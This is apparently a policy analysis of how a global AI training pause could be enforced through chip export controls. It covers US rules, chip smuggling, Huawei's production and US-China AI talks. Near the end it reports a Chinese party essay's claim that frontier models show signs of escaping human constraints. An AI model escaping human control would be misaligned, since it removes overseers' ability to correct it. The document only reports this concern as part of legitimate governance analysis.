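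| H100-class chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often suggest 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling for a training run. A holdout with 1,000 chips could reach that ceiling in under ten months without importing anything.

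Suppose a pause stops the frontier at 10²⁷ operations, an illustrative figure. A developer with 100,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, could perform that many operations in four months, while a holdout with 10,000 H100-class chips would need almost eight years. This apparent safety margin assumes that training methods don't improve and chips don't wear out.

To account for wear, I assume that 10% of the remaining chips fail each year and that the holdout cannot replace them. This is slightly above the rate in one large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a repair or restart, so 10% may be too high.

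If nobody improves training methods, wear increases the time that the holdout with 10,000 chips needs from eight years to about 17. A holdout with 1,000 chips never reaches the required computation, because its chips wear out after about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

If methods keep improving, chip failure makes little difference. At the rate Egan cites, the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so after three years the paused level takes 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁷. The holdout that started with 10,000 chips still has 7,290 and can finish the run in 175 days, seven weeks longer than if none had failed. Even the holdout with 1,000 chips could start after five years and finish within nine months. Chips would have to fail at about 65% a year to cancel out progress at this rate.

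A holdout working alone would probably progress more slowly than the whole field has, especially if the coalition had stopped publishing its research. It would also only have caught up with the paused frontier. But for a modest holdout, whether research into more efficient training continues matters much more than how quickly its hardware fails.

A cut-off would do little to prevent a breakout by China in the short run. If China put a tenth of its roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents into one training run, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in under six months. The United States has several times as many chips. Even if its allies denied it new processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, it could still train frontier models for years. A cut-off is therefore most useful against states with few chips and least useful against China and the United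 States, the two states whose restraint is most important to a pause.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose to deal with the stock of chips by changing the hardware, for instance so that chips work only with a licence that the authorities can decline to renew. They concede that such hardware isn't ready. It also wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary chips already in data centres.

### What the United States allows in December 2026

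The United States has both loosened and tightened its policy on selling chips to China this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials decide case by case whether to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, which they had previously refused by default. The H200 has about the same raw processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Officials still refuse stronger chips by default. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff.

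From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The figures come from licence data that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November.

Far fewer chips have arrived. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Grunewald estimates that by November only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy (2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). One obstacle is Beijing, which has been issuing its own import licences case by case, and companies must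 keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Until last month it was also generally legal for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American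 companies, and threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running continuously, these chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 38 days. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large run among several sites that each fall below the threshold.

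The rule does not cover chips already in China. Guidance from May 2026 likewise let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. To enforce a pause, a coalition would probably have to reverse this policy.

The US government, whose consent matters most, is also divided. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that President Trump had approved new curbs three times while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled them. When the remote-access rule finally came out, Lutnick's own department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that older Nvidia chips needed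 no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). A coalition that relied on American export law would also depend on the outcome of such disputes.

### How much leaks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He added in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone.

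Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. The true figure could be lower because some allegations may be false, or higher because some smuggling may go unnoticed. Epoch AI adjusted for both and reached a median estimate of about 660,000, according to the technology company SoftwareSeni.

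Senators asked most about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, and its case shows why the numbers are so uncertain. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia at first failed to find about 50,000 of them in an audit, then said after further visits that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

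Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the new rule could take away a large amount of that power, though only from the rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies can use abroad.

Chipmaking tools also get past export controls. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of $126 million worth of equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). Tools should be easier to track than chips, since there are fewer of them and they need the maker's help to keep running.

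Part of the danger to a pause comes from holdouts much smaller than China. Ten thousand chips would be enough for the modest holdout in the example above, and that is only about 3% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Controls that slow a great power's progress may still let through enough chips to supply a small state.

### What China can withhold

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, mining about 70% of the world's supply and refining about 90%. Magnets made from rare earths go into cars, weapons and precision machinery, including chipmaking tools.

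In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Some carmakers in other countries stopped production lines within weeks because they had few rare-earth magnets in stock. In October, China announced wider rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology. Three weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the wider rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

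That exchange is good evidence that China can make the United States withdraw a chip-related control. A rare-earth cut-off acts faster than a chip cut-off, because factories use up magnets and have to keep buying them, while a data centre can run the same chips for years. If a coalition tried to coerce China into a pause by withholding chips, its members might run short of magnets long before China ran short of computing power. China's leverage will probably shrink with use too, since its 2010 limits on rare-earth exports prompted foreign industries to innovate.

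On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover setting up restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. These controls would put much less pressure on the United States than a magnet shortage would, because American developers don't depend on Chinese models. But they could help a pause that China joined, by giving Beijing a legal way to deny countries outside the pause the know-how to build a cluster.

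### Should governments save the chokepoint for a pause?

The argument for strict controls now starts from the stock of chips a rival holds, because a later agreement would have to locate, inspect or switch off each one. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cited estimates that the H200 policy would let China buy just under a million of the chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips its factories were likely to make this year. A million H200s would increase China's stock by more than half, based on Epoch AI data, and no coalition could take them back.

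The opposing argument is that using a chokepoint weakens it, because restricted countries build their own supply chains. Sastry et al. and Egan both list this as a risk. China is already replacing some of the inputs it cannot buy. Repeated use also strains the allies whose companies lose sales. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix run large factories in China and now depend on annual American licences to send tools there.

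Using controls for other purposes also makes them less useful as a threat. A coalition cannot deter China by threatening to withhold extreme ultraviolet machines, because China already doesn't get them. The coalition could offer to lift the ban if China joined a pause, but China would have to believe that the United States wouldn't reimpose it over another dispute. Lifting the ban would also help China build the chips it would need for a breakout.

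Selling chips, by contrast, keeps buyers dependent on American suppliers, who can cut them off later, but it also gives buyers a larger stock to use after a cut-off. Huang argues that America gains when the world builds its AI on American technology, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The better choice depends on how soon a government expects to need the cut-off. If a pause might begin within two or three years, keeping buyers' stocks small matters more, because few countries could replace their suppliers in that time. If a pause is ten years away, keeping buyers dependent could matter more, provided the dependence lasts.

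US leverage over China from chip sales probably won't last. Beijing has let in only a small fraction of the chips that Washington approved, apparently to protect demand for Chinese ones, so the United States cannot count on making China dependent by selling it more. I think there is a better case for restricting sales to China than for selling chips to preserve leverage.

Dependence is more likely to last in countries that make no advanced chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. But if the Emirates imported 500,000 H100-class chips, as its 2025 agreement would allow in a single year, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 58 days. American companies could refuse to run such a training job in data centres they operated there, but that would work only as long as the host government did not seize the chips.

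## China's chip industry since 2022: a second source of supply

Chokepoints give a coalition power over a holdout only if the holdout cannot buy chips elsewhere. China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Its largest producer, Huawei, will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even that small output is far more than the ten thousand or so chips that could eventually be enough for a small state to catch up with a paused frontier.

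### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so China's total may be about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. American-aligned supply is also larger than Nvidia's output, since Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips too.

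Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations a second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at the low-precision arithmetic often used to run models. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this quarter, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72, but data moves more slowly between distant chips in the Huawei system. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

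Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. About four in five of the chips made for it failed to meet specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. It also competes with Huawei for production capacity at the same factories.

People have often underestimated Huawei's output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. Huawei seems to have made about 800,000. The article's main conclusion has held up better. It calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 even if it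 made 800,000 chips, and 4% in 2026 even if it made two million.

Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Nvidia, which wants to sell in China, has the opposite interest, and so does Huawei. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Epoch AI has no chips to sell or policy to defend, but it takes important inputs from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, so agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weak confirmation.

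### The memory shortage

Much of Huawei's output still contains foreign parts. Analysts who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of the processors through another company, despite American controls. Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

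The table divides Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by source of memory. The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
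| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That figure leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip, which uses a cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in volume. With the 950PR included, Chinese memory could support about 500,000 H100 equivalents this year, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which takes many calculations for each byte of data. Pretraining also takes a lot of calculation, so a government without better chips might train on these, though less efficiently.

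China's main hope for better memory is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT plans to start limited production of an advanced type, HBM3E, by the end of the year. But only 20% to 30% of its chips are usable, compared with about 70% for the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

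*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping the memory under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory therefore looks optimistic for this year, unless Huawei has a domestic supplier it hasn't disclosed. The shortage has already led Huawei to raise the price of its 950DT chip by 60%.

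The memory shortage should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100 equivalents a year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia might make nearly a hundred million. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, but about as much as the world's stock in Stanford's 2026 count. If a pause held the frontier at a fixed level, the number of chips Huawei made would matter more than how its output compared with Nvidia's.

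### Making processors with older machines

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors that Huawei no longer gets from TSMC. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with deep ultraviolet light. This takes longer and gives each chip more chances to fail.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. A TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges", meaning that many chips would not work. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* describes a more favourable analysis by SemiAnalysis, which found that SMIC had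 matched the density of some processes that use extreme ultraviolet light. The two analyses are compatible because a teardown can measure a chip's density but not the factory's yield.

SMIC reached this point with machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese-made ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. It also has the capacity to make many more AI processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced processes in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei's planned Ascend output would need at most 20,000. For now, memory limits Huawei more than processors do.

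China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale around 2019. A team copying a proven design may need less time, but the machine also needs mirrors to focus the light, and these are extremely hard to make. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030.

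Huawei's alternative is to stack two layers of processor, which packs more transistors into the same area without finer printing. China can still import most of the tools for joining the layers. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

### How much did the controls cause?

China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the American controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan in its first phase. In 2015 it set a target, in its Made in China 2025 industrial plan, of producing 70% of the country's core components and materials domestically within ten years. CXMT and Cambricon were both founded in 2016. By July 2022, SMIC was making simple chips with a 7-nanometre process, from which it later developed N+3.

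October 2022 is also too late a starting point for judging the effects of American pressure, because the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020. Some of China's progress by 2022 was therefore already a response to these restrictions.

The clearest change since then is that Chinese companies buy a larger share of their AI chips from domestic suppliers. Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecasts that foreign suppliers together will have 21% of China's market for AI servers in 2026, down from 34% in 2025 (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chinese chip companies such as Huawei would have 56%, and Chinese internet companies'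 own designs would have 23%.

Other estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. It was a little under 60% in the year covered by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, while Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein projects 8% for 2026. Both figures point to a fall, but its size is unclear because analysts may count chips, servers or revenue.

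Spending rose too. The third phase of the national fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about as much as the first two phases combined. China's purchases of chipmaking tools grew from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, partly because companies were stocking up before further restrictions. The controls seem to have redirected existing firms more than they created new ones. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which had concentrated on older kinds of chip, has moved into advanced production under government pressure. Chinese AI developers have also begun designing their own chips (Li, 2026, *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*).

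American controls only partly explain this, because Beijing has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. After Washington reopened sales of the H200, Washington approved far more chips than Beijing let in. But earlier American controls may have made Beijing more willing to risk turning chips away, by showing how suddenly the supply could stop.

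The state-owned *Global Times* mostly credits Beijing for the industry's progress. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese economist attributes the progress to years of research and state support but concedes that China still lags in advanced manufacturing. The article adds that American restrictions increased the urgency. A later *Global Times* article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), quotes industry observers who think the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether the restrictions tighten or relax. They may be right, though Beijing would also like Washington to believe this.

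The best argument that the controls sped up self-reliance is that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers. While Nvidia chips were freely available, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Now that many have no choice, they find its faults and help fix them, and their orders pay for new factories. Soviet chipmakers had no such customers. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and American sanctions had given it a captive market, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. After the United States restricted remote access to chips in November, leading Chinese developers indicated that they would switch to Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

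The best argument that the controls held China back is that it would have had more total computing power without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had typically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies could buy 20% of Nvidia's output this year, they would get 4.6 million H100 equivalents, more than four times what all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce. Even 10% would be twice that production. China's share would probably have fallen anyway as American companies bought more, but it would have had to fall below 5% for Chinese production to match it. Without the controls, SMIC could also have bought better machines, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC and Korean memory.

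Both arguments are probably right. China makes a larger share of its own AI chips than it would have without the controls, but it has fewer chips in total. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, because the number of Nvidia chips China did not get is easy to estimate, whereas nobody knows how fast Huawei would have improved in an open market. If China broke a pause, having fewer chips would slow it down, but its greater domestic production would make it harder for other countries to stop it by withholding chips.

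### Does China export AI chips?

China has exported few AI chips so far. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. In June, Kessler told Congress that most or all of Huawei's chips would stay in China.

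China exported $216 billion worth of integrated circuits in the first seven months of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to its customs figures. That total can be misleading because it covers every kind of chip, including memory and the simple processors in cars and appliances.

Huawei has little reason to export while it cannot meet demand at home. Foreign buyers also face legal risks, since the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. Both obstacles could weaken. Some investors expect Huawei's production to rise above 100,000 chips a month, according to Yicai Global, although Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already implies an average of 125,000. If supply caught up with Chinese demand, exporting would be an obvious way to keep the factories busy. A government that had refused to join a pause might also care less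 about American rules than a company that needs American customers.

### A pause with China outside it, or inside

A coalition without China could not reliably deny chips to anyone. A small holdout that wanted the computing power of 10,000 H100s could buy 20,000 Ascend 950DTs. These would cost about $400 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, and would take up 1.3% of Huawei's 2026 output. Beijing could spare that many for an ally even during a shortage.

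The coalition could not wait for China's existing chips to wear out, either. If 10% of its roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents failed each year, China would lose about 170,000. Huawei could replace almost three times that number with chips that use Chinese memory, if the slower 950PR is included.

New Chinese chips alone might be enough for a breakout. Suppose again that a pause stops the frontier at 10²⁷ operations. If Huawei really makes 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory this year, they could perform that many operations in about eight months at the 40% efficiency typical of large training runs. If Huawei's weaker software halved that efficiency, they would take sixteen months. If training methods kept improving at the rate Egan cites, then three years into the pause the same chips could match that frontier in two to three weeks at most.

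The coalition would keep some leverage, because SMIC's older lithography machines still need foreign parts and servicing. But it would have to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop both, and that would give Chinese toolmakers another reason to learn how to provide them.

If China joined, the coalition would control nearly all of the world's AI chip production and could deny holdouts both Chinese and non-Chinese chips. It would also have a second set of factories to inspect. Besides SMIC's factories, these would include the ones Huawei is building and those of several Huawei-linked companies in southern China that are preparing to make advanced chips. Inspectors could not treat the existence of such a factory as evidence of cheating, because SMIC uses the same process to make Huawei's phone processors and AI chips.

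High-bandwidth memory would be easier to count for now, because only CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, are beginning to make it in China. But counting it would miss the 950PR, which doesn't need any. CXMT makes high-bandwidth memory from ordinary memory chips, so the company could shift more of its production that way. Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory to take up more than 30% of CXMT's capacity by 2030, up from 9% this year, and two more Chinese companies may be making it by then.

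Inspectors might therefore do better to count the chips where companies install them. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Together they would match the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in roughly a year. Their electricity use would make the site hard to conceal.

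## US-China talks and whether China would join a pause

China's decision would matter more to a pause than any other state's except that of the United States. If the United States and its allies paused without China, the pause could last only until Chinese developers caught up, probably within about a year. If China joined, the two governments would have authority over nearly all frontier developers and most of the world's AI chips. It seems that no other state could then reach the frontier alone any time soon. But many chips and models have already left the two countries.

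### Could a third state get there alone?

Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, or roughly three million H100 equivalents, which is more than China has. But these chips are spread across dozens of countries, and American companies own many of them. To reach the frontier alone, a state would need to control a large number itself. The United Arab Emirates could come closest. If it took over the 500,000 chips that its 2025 agreement allows it to import in a single year, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months. It has no developer near the frontier, though it could try to hire people with the necessary expertise.

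Open-weight models would help such a state. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Suppose the paused frontier took 10²⁷ operations to reach and the best open model took a third as many. If a holdout with 10,000 H100-class chips could build directly on the open model, it would still need more than five years to do the remaining two-thirds of the computation, compared with almost eight years from scratch. A state with 500,000 chips would save less than three weeks by starting from the open model. In this example, the number of chips matters far more than access to the open model.

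The example leaves out two ways published models could help more. A developer can cheaply close part of the gap by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, though this alone doesn't take anyone past the frontier. Open models can also help a small team look for more efficient training methods, and those methods could take the team past the frontier.

A third state with thousands of chips probably couldn't reach the frontier soon, but one that hosts hundreds of thousands might be able to. China's joining a pause would make this less likely, because Beijing could stop its developers from publishing stronger models and Huawei from selling chips to holdouts, although nobody can recall the models already published.

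### From Bletchley to Washington

The United States and China first endorsed a joint warning about frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit in Britain. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union adopted, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but committed them to little more than studying the risks together. On the summit's second day, a smaller group without China backed government testing of new models.

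In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. No second round followed under President Joe Biden. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three months later China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which the new Trump administration refused to sign.

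Formal talks resumed in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, and China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on the subject, according to CCTV News. Days later Xi visited Washington. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

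Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Tariff negotiators are now in charge, which could make it easier to trade chips for commitments on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

### How the two governments describe the agreement

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) match on the main points but use different terms. Officials on each side have since emphasised different things.

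| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Topics officials stressed | Testing models before release, human judgement | Preventing misuse, human control |
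| Wider governance | No "drift toward global governance" | The UN as the main channel |

The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report doesn't mention this. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. American documents now use it for AI in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating about AI far beyond human ability.

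The last row of the table matters more because it concerns how many states should take part. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, as saying the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". Two days after the Washington announcement, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new arrangement followed the American approach. Guo answered that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role but remained willing to talk to the United States, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. A pause that only the two countries signed at first would therefore suit Washington's preferred format better than Beijing's.

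### Did the November exchange happen?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. If the promised exchange meant this meeting, as The Korea Times had understood it, then the exchange took place. It is unclear whether Bessent and He also held a separate session of their dialogue. The governments had not announced a date for one by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

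The best-reported result is an understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). An outsider would also struggle to check whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's suggestion.

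Trump went further, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Russian state agency RIA Novosti also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

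### How far this is from a pause

No agreement between the US and China limits training runs. Bessent's plans for the dialogue include comparing ways to test advanced models but no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres or to accept penalties for training a model the other considers dangerous.

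The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but it is still vague. Before the September summit, the Americans proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Public statements don't specify which incidents would count, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do when it receives a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

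The Cold War is a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. SALT I, their first limit on long-range missile launchers, followed eight months later. So an incident channel can come before real limits, though in this case the limits came nine years after the hotline.

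A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state secretly training a banned model would have no reason to report it, so states could use the channel during a pause to warn each other of accidents, but they could not rely on it to learn of a breakout.

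### What Beijing wants

Official Chinese publications have begun to discuss loss of control in terms familiar to Western safety researchers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

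An essay in *Qiushi* suggests that the leadership publicly accepts this kind of argument. The essay doesn't commit the government to a policy, and warning about a danger is much easier than giving up a technology because of it.

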